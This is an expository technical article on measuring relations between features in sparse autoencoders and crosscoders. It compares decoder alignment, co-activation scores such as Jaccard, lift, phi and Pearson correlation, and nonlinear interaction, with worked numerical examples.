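# Measuring interactions between features in sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

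## Sparse dictionaries and three ways in which two features can be related

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small model trained to rewrite each internal activation of a neural network as a sum of a few learned elements, called features. A crosscoder does the same for several layers, or several networks, at once. Both are popular tools for studying language models because people can often name what a single feature responds to. A list of features does not show which of them belong together in the network's computation, so researchers have proposed a number of scores for pairs of features. Most of these scores date from 2025 and 2026, and many were presented in preprints and tested on small models. They measure different things, and it is easy to mistake a high value on one for a high value on another.

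### What a dictionary describes

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use often. Each vector passes through a stack of attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, describes how each layer takes a linear projection of the vector as input and adds its result back to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers process each position separately.

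An MLP layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the entries of its input $x$ by weights $w$, adds the products to a constant bias $b$, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$$

The layer then adds $h$ times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Many language models use a smoother function than ReLU, but it is still nonlinear, and most of what follows depends on that nonlinearity.

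Most neurons do not stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are only roughly at right angles to each other.

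Superposition can, for example, represent three concepts as unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane. The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. Two dimensions can therefore hold three concepts without error as long as only one is present at a time. If the first two are both present at strength 1, they interfere, and the reading for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength.

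Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, saw this trade-off in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data. When the concepts were present most of the time, the networks represented only as many as they had dimensions. As the concepts became rarer, the networks represented more concepts than they had dimensions, at first by putting pairs of them in exactly opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this carries over to real networks.

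### The equations of SAEs and crosscoders

If a network does store many rare concepts as overlapping directions, a dictionary with more entries than dimensions may recover them. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes an activation $f_i$ for every feature $i$, and a decoder adds up the features' directions:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

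Here $W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are biases, and $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, with length 1. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

The L0 of a token is the number of features with a nonzero activation on it. L0 changes only in whole-number steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and the original SAEs penalise the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) instead. This penalty also pulls every active feature towards zero, so the reported activations are systematically too low, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out.

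TopK SAEs drop the penalty. They keep the $k$ largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero, which fixes L0 directly; *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) took the method to a dictionary of 16 million features. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, loosened the rule. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations in the whole batch, wherever they fall. Suppose that an encoder gives four features the values 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on token A, and 2, 1, 0.2 and −1 on token B:

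| Rule | Active on token A | Active on token B | L0 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU alone | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3, 1 |

After training, there is no batch to compare against, so a fixed threshold replaces the comparison. Bussmann and colleagues estimate this threshold by taking the smallest activation that survives in each batch (2 in this one) and averaging over many batches.

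The choice of activation rule affects which features fire together. Features 1 and 2 fire together on both tokens under TopK, but on only one under BatchTopK. Features 1 and 3 never fire together under TopK. The number of active pairs also grows roughly with the square of L0. A token with 32 active features, for example, has 496 active pairs. Bussmann and colleagues found that a BatchTopK dictionary activated a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others, so the number of active pairs ranged from zero to over 3,000.

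Crosscoders keep the same structure and spread it over several places. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, add up contributions from the activations $a^l$ of every layer $l$ to get one shared set of feature activations, and then rebuild each layer with decoder vectors of its own:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{enc}\, a^l(x) + b_{enc}\Big) \qquad\qquad \hat{a}^l(x) = b^l_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d^l_i$$

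The training loss adds the squared reconstruction errors of all layers to a sparsity penalty that weights each feature's activation by the summed lengths of its decoder vectors. The index $l$ can also run over models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains one crosscoder on a student model before distillation, the same student after distillation, and its teacher. It uses BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty, because the L1 penalty can make a feature that the models share look specific to one of them.

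A crosscoder feature has one activation on a token but a separate decoder direction for each layer or model. Lindsey and colleagues found that most features' directions drifted substantially across layers, though they were far more stable than expected by chance. Directions can differ more between two models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version of it and measured the cosine similarity between each shared feature's two decoder vectors. The values peaked near 1, with a tail that reached below zero. The similarity between two features' directions therefore depends on the layer or model in which it is measured.

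### Alignment, co-activation and interaction

Two features can be related through the directions of their decoder vectors. Decoder alignment is the cosine similarity between these vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It depends only on the dictionary's weights, so computing it doesn't require running any text through the model.

Two features can also be related through the text they activate on. They co-activate when both have a positive activation on the same token, and counting such tokens in a large sample measures how often this happens.

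Lastly, they can interact, which is to say that their joint effect on some later quantity differs from the sum of their separate effects. The quantity might be the output of a neuron or the score that the model gives to a possible next word. Write $E$ for its value with both features present, with only one of them, or with neither. The interaction is the second difference:

$$\Delta_{ij} = E(\text{both}) - E(i \text{ alone}) - E(j \text{ alone}) + E(\text{neither})$$

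The last term adds the baseline back, because both middle terms contain it and subtracting them removes it one time too many.

Each relation can hold without the other two. For example, a feature that fires only on the token "Monday" and one that fires only on "Tuesday" may well have close decoder vectors, since similar words follow either day. But no token is both, so the features never co-activate, and they have little or no joint effect on ordinary text.

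Two features can co-activate without being related in either of the other two ways. For example, a feature for the style of court judgments and a feature for past-tense verbs often fire together, because judgments recount what happened. Their directions can still be unrelated. If one raises the scores of legal words and the other raises the scores of time expressions, each by the same amount whether or not the other is active, their effects add.

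*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates interaction with the word "Starbucks" and the features "star" and "coffee". The two features' directions can be unrelated, and texts about stars seldom mention coffee. Yet on the rare token where both are active, a network could raise the scores of words about a company and its shops, which neither feature would raise on its own. Koromilas and colleagues point out that a linear dictionary cannot distinguish such a composition from co-occurrence. An SAE may instead learn a separate feature for "Starbucks", which hides the interaction. Whether two features interact therefore depends partly on the network and partly on how a particular dictionary happens to divide the network's activations into features.

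In practice, these relations occur together. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom report a feature for "some of" and a feature for "all of" that fire together in varying proportions. As the first weakens and the second strengthens, the text moves from phrases like "many of" to phrases like "almost all of". Counting how often the two features fire together does not show whether their joint effect on later layers differs from the sum of their separate effects.

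### Why a sum in the dictionary need not stay a sum

Within the reconstruction itself there is nothing to measure. Feature $i$ contributes $f_i d_i$ to $\hat{x}$ whatever else is active. If $r$ stands for the bias and all the other features, the second difference of the reconstruction is

$$(r + f_i d_i + f_j d_j) - (r + f_i d_i) - (r + f_j d_j) + r = 0$$

for every pair and every token. The linear decoder guarantees this by construction, even where the network does something far more complicated with the same activations.

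That something starts at the next ReLU. Let two features add fixed amounts to a neuron's input, on top of a baseline that the neuron's bias and the rest of the residual stream provide:

| Baseline | Amounts added by i and j | Output: neither, i, j, both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +1, +1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | +1, +1 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0 |
| 0 | +2, −2 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | −2 |

With a baseline of −1.5, the neuron acts as a logical "and" because neither feature can activate it alone. With a baseline of 3, the effects of the same two features add exactly because every total lies on the linear part of the ReLU. In the last row, one feature cancels the effect the other would have had. The baseline includes the other active features, so a pair may interact on one token and not on the next. A score computed only from the two decoder vectors therefore cannot fully capture the interaction.

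The linear interaction assumption is that the nonlinear parts of the network act approximately linearly on features, so that feeding a sum of features through a layer gives about the same result as feeding each one through separately and adding the results. This differs from the linear representation hypothesis, which is that the activations are themselves sums of meaningful directions. A crosscoder could reconstruct every activation without error, which would be strong evidence for linear representation, and the linear interaction assumption could still be false. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives an interaction score for pairs of features from the error that treating features as independent causes in MLP layers.

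A dictionary lists features but not how they are computed from one another, as a hypothetical case from Lindsey and colleagues shows. Two features are present from some layer onwards, MLP layers two and three steps later combine them through an "and" into a third feature, and all three then persist. Separate SAEs for the five layers would list 13 features. An ideal crosscoder would list only three, but those entries alone would not show that the third feature is the "and" of the first two. Recovering that relationship requires describing a circuit, the set of causal links between the features, and the description would begin with the interaction between the first two.

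### Too many pairs to test

One could in principle skip the scores and measure the second difference for every pair. The obstacle is arithmetic. Both the dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and the one for GPT-2 small in *PolySAE* have 16,384 features, a modest size. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 16{,}383}{2} = 134{,}209{,}536$$

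Many pairs can share the runs with only one feature present or with neither, but each pair needs at least one run with both. At a hundred runs a second, testing about 134 million pairs takes fifteen and a half days for a single passage of text. A dictionary of 131,072 features has 8.6 billion pairs, and one of 16 million has more than a hundred trillion.

Most pairs of features rarely fire together, which reduces the number of tests needed. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) reports counts for about six billion pairs of features from adjacent layers. For layers 4 and 5, at least 96 percent of the pairs fired together ten times or fewer in a sample of two million tokens. The share fell to 86 percent with ten million tokens, so the smaller sample made some pairs look rarer than they were. Testing only the pairs that are active on a given token takes little compute for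 that token, but at 496 pairs per token, ten million tokens still require about five billion tests.

Researchers therefore need scores that take little compute and rank the pairs worth examining near the top. The obvious first step is to count how often two features are active together. But filtering by frequency discards pairs that may matter because they have a strong joint effect when an unusual input activates both features, even though the two are almost never active together in the sample.

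## Counting how often two features fire together

Counting co-activations starts with deciding, for each feature and each token, whether the feature fires. For two features $i$ and $j$, a sample of $N$ tokens then gives a table of four counts: $n_{11}$ tokens on which both fire, $n_{10}$ on which only $i$ fires, $n_{01}$ on which only $j$ fires, and $n_{00}$ on which neither fires. Dividing the totals $n_i = n_{11} + n_{10}$ and $n_j = n_{11} + n_{01}$ by $N$ gives the firing rates $p_i$ and $p_j$. Most co-activation scores are functions of these four counts and differ mainly in how they handle the firing rates.

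### Counts, conditional rates and Jaccard similarity

Suppose that in a sample of 10,000 tokens two features fire on 200 tokens each, and on 100 of them together:

| | j fires | j silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| i fires | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| i silent | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Features $i$ and $j$ fire together on 100 tokens. If they fired independently, $j$ would be active on about 2 percent of $i$'s 200 tokens, which is 4. A dense feature that fires on 5,000 tokens, half of the total, could also share 100 tokens with $i$, but chance alone would produce that many. The raw count is the same for both pairs, even though the first pair is strongly associated and the second is not associated at all.

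The conditional rate divides the count by one feature's total:

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{11}}{n_i} \qquad\qquad P(i \mid j) = \frac{n_{11}}{n_j}$$

For the two sparse features, both rates are 0.5. If the dense feature replaces $j$, the first rate is still 0.5, but the second drops to 0.02. The first rate alone doesn't distinguish the two cases because it isn't compared with a baseline, and the dense feature's overall firing rate is already 0.5.

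The asymmetry is useful when one feature fires only on tokens where another also fires. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* computes both rates for pairs of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. It defines "necessity" as the share of the later feature's tokens on which the earlier one also fired, and "sufficiency" as the share of the earlier feature's tokens on which the later one also fired. A layer-2 feature for mentions of Estonia had two layer-1 features with a necessity of at least 0.999, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. The two therefore fired together on at least 99.8 percent of the Estonia feature's tokens. The paper interprets this pattern as an approximate "and". Necessity alone is weak evidence for that, because it doesn't show whether the Estonia feature fires whenever the other two do. A feature that is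 active on nearly every token would also have high necessity for almost any later feature.

Jaccard similarity divides the joint firings by the number of tokens on which at least one of the two features fires:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{n_{11}}{n_i + n_j - n_{11}}$$

The two sparse features have a Jaccard similarity of 100/300, or 0.33. Jaccard excludes $n_{00}$, which matters because sparse features are inactive on most tokens. The simple matching coefficient, $(n_{11} + n_{00})/N$, counts tokens where neither feature fires as agreement. It gives the sparse pair 0.98, but it also gives 0.96 to two features that fire on 200 tokens each and never together.

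Jaccard similarity also doesn't correct for the overlap expected by chance. Two dense features that each fire on 5,000 tokens, independently of each other, share about 2,500. Their Jaccard similarity is about 2,500/7,500, or 0.33, so Jaccard ranks this unrelated pair the same as the strongly associated pair.

### Lift, mutual information and phi

Lift divides the observed joint rate by the rate that independence would give, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) is its logarithm:

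$$\text{lift}_{ij} = \frac{n_{11}/N}{p_i\, p_j} = \frac{N\, n_{11}}{n_i\, n_j} \qquad\qquad \text{PMI}_{ij} = \log \text{lift}_{ij}$$

The two sparse features have a lift of 0.01/(0.02 × 0.02) = 25, or a PMI of 4.6 bits. Replacing one of them with the dense feature lowers the lift to 0.01/(0.02 × 0.5) = 1 and the PMI to zero.

Lift is unreliable for rare features. It is at most one divided by the larger of the two firing rates, so a pair that includes a feature firing on half of all tokens never exceeds 2, while pairs of very rare features can have very large values. Two features that fire on two tokens each and share one of them have a lift of 2,500, which is a hundred times that of the pair with 100 shared tokens but rests on a single token. Normalised PMI reduces the gap by dividing PMI by $-\log(n_{11}/N)$, which caps it at 1. The well-supported pair then scores 0.70 and the single-token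 pair 0.85. Because the single-token pair still ranks higher, a minimum count remains necessary.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used normalised PMI to search collections of documents for unexpected pairings. Normalised PMI tends to rank rare but consistent pairings highly. They planted ten generated texts, with pairings such as Croatian and emojis, among 990 others, and recovered the pairings with this score. A language model given the same texts found them only for some shuffled orders of the texts.

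The phi coefficient compares the joint count with chance by subtraction and then divides by the spread of the two features:

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_i (N-n_i)\, n_j (N-n_j)}}$$

Phi is the correlation coefficient applied to two columns of ones and zeros. For the two sparse features, phi is (970,000 − 10,000)/1,960,000, or about 0.49. With the dense feature it is zero, because $n_{11}n_{00}$ and $n_{10}n_{01}$ are both 490,000.

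The next table adds two cases, a feature whose 200 tokens all lie inside another feature's 2,000 and a pair that never fires together.

| Pair, in 10,000 tokens | Joint firings | P(second given first) | Jaccard | Lift | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200, associated | 100 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 25 | 0.49 |
| 200 and 5,000, independent | 100 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 5,000 and 5,000, independent | 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
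| 200 inside 2,000 | 200 | 1 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.29 |
| 200 and 200, exclusive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |

Phi reaches 1 only when both features fire on exactly the same tokens. In the nested pair, the narrow feature never fires without the broad one, but phi is still only 0.29, the highest value possible given their firing rates. A specific feature and its general counterpart will therefore often rank low on phi and high on a conditional rate.

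For sparse features, phi also cannot fall far below zero. The exclusive pair never fires together, yet its phi is only −0.02. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) computed phi for all of the roughly 209 million pairs in a dictionary of 20,480 features trained on GPT-2 large. About 76 percent of the values were negative, and the median was around −0.0005. The most strongly co-active pairs reached about 0.13, far below the 0.49 in the worked example.

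A surplus of slightly negative values is what competition for a limited number of active slots would produce. Let $b_i$ be 1 when feature $i$ fires and 0 otherwise, so that the $b_i$ add up to L0. Then

$$\text{Var}(L0) = \sum_i \text{Var}(b_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} \text{Cov}(b_i, b_j)$$

A TopK dictionary keeps L0 constant, so the variance of L0 is zero and the covariances between features must add up to a negative number to cancel the features' individual variances. The features therefore cannot all be independent, and a slightly negative phi may reflect the activation rule rather than the text.

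Full mutual information uses all four cells of the table. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) divides it by the geometric mean of the two features' entropies and forms clusters from the top one percent of pairs. This score doesn't distinguish positive from negative association, so two features score 1 when one fires exactly where the other is silent, the same as two identical features.

### Correlating activation strengths

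All of these scores treat a faint activation like a strong one. The Pearson correlation uses the strengths $f_i$ and $f_j$ themselves:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\overline{f_i f_j} - \bar f_i\, \bar f_j}{\sqrt{\big(\overline{f_i^2} - \bar f_i^{\,2}\big)\big(\overline{f_j^2} - \bar f_j^{\,2}\big)}}$$

The bars are averages over all tokens, including those where the features are silent. Firing strengths can greatly change the correlation. If the two sparse features with 100 shared tokens both fire at strength 5 on those tokens and at strength 1 when only one fires, their correlation is 0.96. If the two strengths are swapped, it falls to 0.02. Phi is 0.49 in both cases because the table of firings is the same.

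Including the zeros can also obscure a trade-off between features. Suppose two features fire on the same 200 of 10,000 tokens, with strengths 5 and 1 on half of them and 1 and 5 on the other half. The correlation on those 200 tokens is exactly −1, because one feature is strong whenever the other is weak. The correlation over all 10,000 tokens is +0.38, because both features are zero on the other 9,800. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that features for "some of" and "all of" trade off against each other. Those features could produce this pattern, and neither a count nor a Pearson correlation over all tokens would detect it.

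Some studies skip the centring and sum the products $f_i f_j$ over all inputs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds its co-activation matrix this way and treats each entry as a measure of how often two features are active together. But the entry also depends on how strongly they fire. 100 shared tokens add 100 to the entry if both features fire at strength 1, and 2,500 if both fire at strength 5. Like the raw count, the sum also has no baseline.

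### Thresholds, windows and the choice of text

An activation threshold is meant to remove noise, but it can also change phi substantially. In the example where both features are strong on their shared tokens and weak elsewhere, a threshold of 1.5 leaves them firing only on the same 100 tokens, and phi rises from 0.49 to 1. If the features are instead weak on their shared tokens and strong elsewhere, the same threshold removes every joint firing, and phi drops to −0.01.

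Researchers have used quite different activation thresholds to decide when a feature counts as firing. Clarke and colleagues required an activation above 1.5 in GPT-2 small. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, counted anything above one millionth. A fixed threshold is hard to justify when features differ in scale. A threshold of 1.5 removes three quarters of the range of a feature that peaks at 2, but only 3 percent of the range of one that peaks at 50. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* sets the threshold at 20 percent of each feature's maximum, which adjusts for scale but means that a single extreme token can set the threshold.

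BatchTopK selects activations across a whole batch, so a feature can fire on a token in one run and not in the next. Levinson fixed a separate threshold for each feature so that the feature would fire about as often as it did under BatchTopK.

The next choice is the window, the stretch of text within which two firings count as joint. A feature for "plaintiff" and one for "judge" seldom fire on the same token but often fire in the same document. Longer windows capture such pairs, along with many accidental ones. Two independent features that each fire on one token in a thousand coincide on one token in a million. If their firings are also spread evenly through the text, each appears in about 23 percent of 256-token blocks, and both appear in about 5 percent. Similarly spread features that fire on 2 percent of tokens appear in over 99 percent of blocks, so a block-level count is almost useless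 for identifying which features they are related to.

Lift and phi correct for the higher firing rates if they use rates computed over blocks, but they don't remove the effect of topic. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) shows one way to measure this effect for a single feature. It counts how often the feature fires in two adjacent chunks of the same document, and compares that with chunks of matched length from different documents. Counting feature $i$ in one chunk and feature $j$ in the next would extend the comparison to pairs.

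Topic can create an association even at the level of single tokens. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens come from court judgments, and that two features fire only there, independently and on 200 tokens each. They fire together on 40 tokens. The lift is 1 within the judgments but 10 over the whole sample, where phi is 0.18. Jiang and colleagues found a real case when they counted pairs over whole documents from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. Features for questions and answers co-occurred with features for software. The texts were discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites and a major source for the Pile, so the association came from the makeup of the corpus. Partial correlation, which holds other features fixed, is one attempt to remove common causes of this kind.

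Special tokens can have a similar effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the marker that opens a text activated so many features at once that Clarke and colleagues had to leave all such markers out of their counts.

### How much text a count needs

If two features fire independently, the expected number of joint firings is $N p_i p_j$. For two features that each fire on one token in a thousand, this gives 2 joint firings in a sample of two million tokens, 10 in ten million and 100 in a hundred million. The random variation in such a count is roughly its square root, so a count of 10 is uncertain by about a third and a count of 100 by about a tenth.

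Small counts matter because there are so many pairs. Suppose two adjacent layers have 24,576 features each, as in the GPT-2 small dictionaries of *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, and every feature fires independently on one token in 10,000. In ten million tokens, a pair should fire together 0.1 times on average. About 93,000 of the 604 million pairs would still fire together three or more times by chance. Each of these would have a lift of at least 30, so a list of the highest lifts would be full of them.

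*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* treats ten or fewer joint firings as too few to trust. In layers 4 and 5, the share of feature pairs with so few joint firings was at least 96 percent at two million tokens and still 86 percent at ten million. This is an early result about method from one small model, and it doesn't establish that ten million tokens are enough.

The paper justifies stopping at ten million tokens by comparing the results with those from a hundred million. The sets of pairs that never fired together overlapped by 97.7 percent between the two samples, and the Pearson correlations differed by 0.00019 on average. But that average covers billions of pairs, most with correlations close to zero in both samples, so it is weak evidence about the rare pairs whose scores depend on a handful of tokens.

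Levinson's two experiments show how quickly the amount of data needed grows with the size of the dictionary. On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 features, about 64 active per token and 35 million tokens, two features with the average firing rate would fire together about 340 times by chance. On Gemma 2 9B, with 65,536 features, about 100 active per token and five million tokens, they would do so about 12 times. Levinson called the Gemma scan underpowered, and the differences in phi it found between dictionaries were small and inconsistent. Most features fire less often than the average, so a typical pair would fire together by chance even fewer times.

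Memory is a smaller obstacle, because the activations don't have to be stored. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* used ten million tokens and twelve layers, which would have produced three trillion activations to store. It instead processed 4,096 tokens at a time and added each batch to running totals. Joint counts require one number per pair of features, and firing rates require one per feature. Pearson correlation also requires the sums of $f_i$, $f_i^2$ and $f_i f_j$. The finished scores, four for every pair of features across eleven pairs of layers, took up about 100 gigabytes, and those below 0.1 were set to zero. Storage grows with the square of the dictionary size. At four bytes per pair, a single table takes 2.4 gigabytes for 24,576 features and 69 gigabytes for 131,072.

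### What clusters of co-active features look like

Clarke and colleagues counted how often features fired together in existing dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. For each pair, they divided the number of tokens on which both features fired by the number on which either fired, giving the Jaccard similarity. They then linked every pair in a graph and removed the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 features, which left most features alone. For the remaining groups, they collected tokens that activated the group and plotted the activation strengths along their main directions of variation.

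Many pairs of features fired together less often than expected by chance from their firing rates, and a smaller number fired together more often. To see whether this depended on the dictionary, Clarke and colleagues compared seven dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 49,152 features. In the larger dictionaries, co-activation was rarer, fewer pairs exceeded the chance level, and the clusters were smaller.

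Part of this trend is arithmetic. If the number of active features per token stays the same, making a dictionary 64 times as wide lowers the average joint firing rate per pair by a factor of about 4,100, whatever the features represent. The limit of 200 features per cluster also changes in relative size, from a quarter of the smallest dictionary to 0.4 percent of the largest. The decline in pairs above the chance level is better evidence that features in wider dictionaries fire more independently, because the chance level also falls with the firing rates.

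Some of the clusters looked like composition, in which two features together express something that neither does alone. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, seven features each fired on one day of the week, and an eighth was linked to all of them. The eighth looked like another "Tuesday" feature when examined alone, but its co-activation with the other seven showed that this label was wrong. It fired alongside the day features when the token had no space in front of it, so "Monday" activated two features at the start of a line but only one in the middle of a sentence.

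Other clusters seemed to come from ambiguity. Five features in layer 8 fired mostly on the word "how", and different ones dominated in "how did you guys meet?" and "how difficult this issue is". On a phrase such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, activation was split between the features. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the model's uncertainty about the meaning, but they did not intervene on the features to test it. They found both kinds of cluster by browsing for interpretable cases, so the examples do not establish how common either kind is.

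A small dictionary may have to combine "red" with "circle", but if a larger one has a feature for red circles, the co-activation from composition would disappear. Co-activation from ambiguity might persist, since a pun needs both meanings at once however many features there are. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) has some indirect evidence on ambiguous words. It measured the share of active features that fire for both senses of a word, and found similar shares in dictionaries of 32,000 features (18 to 32 percent, depending on the layer) and 128,000 features (22 to 33 percent). This result concerns single features that cover two senses, not pairs that fire together, but it suggests that more features alone will not separate the senses.

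*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which concepts have directions at right angles, and finds that an SAE can reconstruct its input better by combining concepts into one feature once they occur together often enough. If real dictionaries do this, a table of co-activations will miss the most closely associated concepts because they no longer have separate features. Absorption, in which one feature fires in place of another on some inputs, may also hide links. It may explain why a cluster in Gemma 2 2B contained features for "two" and "three" but lacked the feature for "one".

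### Co-activation on the scale of documents

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used a much coarser window of 256 tokens. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 exceeded an activation of 1 in each window. They then sorted the features into a few large groups, called lobes, using only how often features occurred in the same windows. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

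They also tested whether features in the same lobe have similar decoder vectors. First, they grouped the features again by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors and measured how well the two groupings agreed. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector. They tried five scores, including Jaccard and simple matching, and phi gave the best match on both tests. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than with random vectors.

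These figures make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how strong the relation is, because with thousands of features even a slight tendency would be many standard deviations from random. The lobes also follow document types so closely that the result may show only that features for code have related directions, which doesn't identify pairs that work together. If phi is chosen because it agrees best with the geometry, the geometry can't then be used as independent confirmation.

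Later work has varied the window and the kind of network. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) groups features by their activation on whole sentences. It pools features from different layers but penalizes placing a feature in a group dominated by distant layers. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) looked for a spatial layout like the one Li and colleagues found, using models trained on single-cell data, and found almost none. Features in the same co-activation group were only 0.075 standard deviations more aligned than features in different groups, and plots of the decoder vectors had no clear shape. This result and Li and colleagues' can both be right, since a difference that small could still be highly significant in a large enough dictionary. But the groups in the cell models were biologically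 meaningful and barely visible in the decoder vectors, so the layout found in one language model is not a general property of sparse dictionaries.

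## Decoder alignment, and how training ties it to co-activation

Li and colleagues tested whether features that fire in the same windows also have similar decoder vectors. Decoder alignment measures that similarity:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

If every decoder vector has length 1, the cosine is the dot product, and one matrix multiplication computes it for all pairs in a dictionary. The cosine uses only the decoder's weights, so it doesn't measure when either feature fires.

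A cosine, like a count, has to be compared with the level expected by chance. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Among the 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 random directions, the largest cosine would be around 0.2. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore weak evidence that two features are related, while one of 0.5 would almost never occur by chance.

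### What a high cosine can mean

A cosine close to 1 means the dictionary contains nearly the same direction twice. The cut-off for "nearly the same" is a convention. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) matched features between separate training runs and counted a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match.

Alignment can also come from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. They trained a probe, a linear classifier, to detect tokens that start with the letter L. Two features had encoder vectors that aligned with the probe, one firing on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues counted this as a split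 because a classifier that used both features was much more accurate than one that used only the better of the two. No token starts with both, so a table of co-activations would not link these features.

Lastly, aligned features interfere with each other's readings, as concepts in superposition do. If two features have a cosine of 0.3 and only the second is active, at strength 10, a neuron that reads along the first feature's direction still receives 3. Small overlaps can add up in this way, and the Babel function measures the worst case for a group of $r$ features:

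$$\mu_1(r) = \max_{|S| = r}\; \max_{j \notin S}\; \sum_{i \in S} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

If a feature has cosines of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with three others, $\mu_1(3)$ is at least 0.9. If those three are all active at strength 1 while the feature itself is silent, they could produce almost the same reading as the feature would at full strength.

### One cosine per layer or model

In a crosscoder, each pair of features has a separate decoder cosine for every layer or model. Suppose two features have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) at one layer, and (3, 0) and (0, 3) at a later one. Their cosine is 0.8 at the first layer and 0 at the second. The features therefore push the model's activations in similar directions at the first layer and in orthogonal directions at the second, although each feature's own activation is the same at both layers.

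The layers can be combined into one number in different ways, with different results. The average of the two cosines is 0.4. Stacking each feature's vectors end to end and taking a single cosine gives 0.8/10 = 0.08, because the longer vectors at the later layer dominate. The cosine is undefined where one of the vectors has zero length, which happens in crosscoders when a feature contributes to only one of two models.

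### Aligned features as alternatives

An ordinary SAE computes all its encoder readings from the same input at once, so an input that activates one feature will often activate others with similar encoder vectors. *From Flat to Hierarchical* replaces this encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects features one at a time. At each step, it finds the feature with the largest dot product with the unexplained part of the input, then subtracts that feature's contribution.

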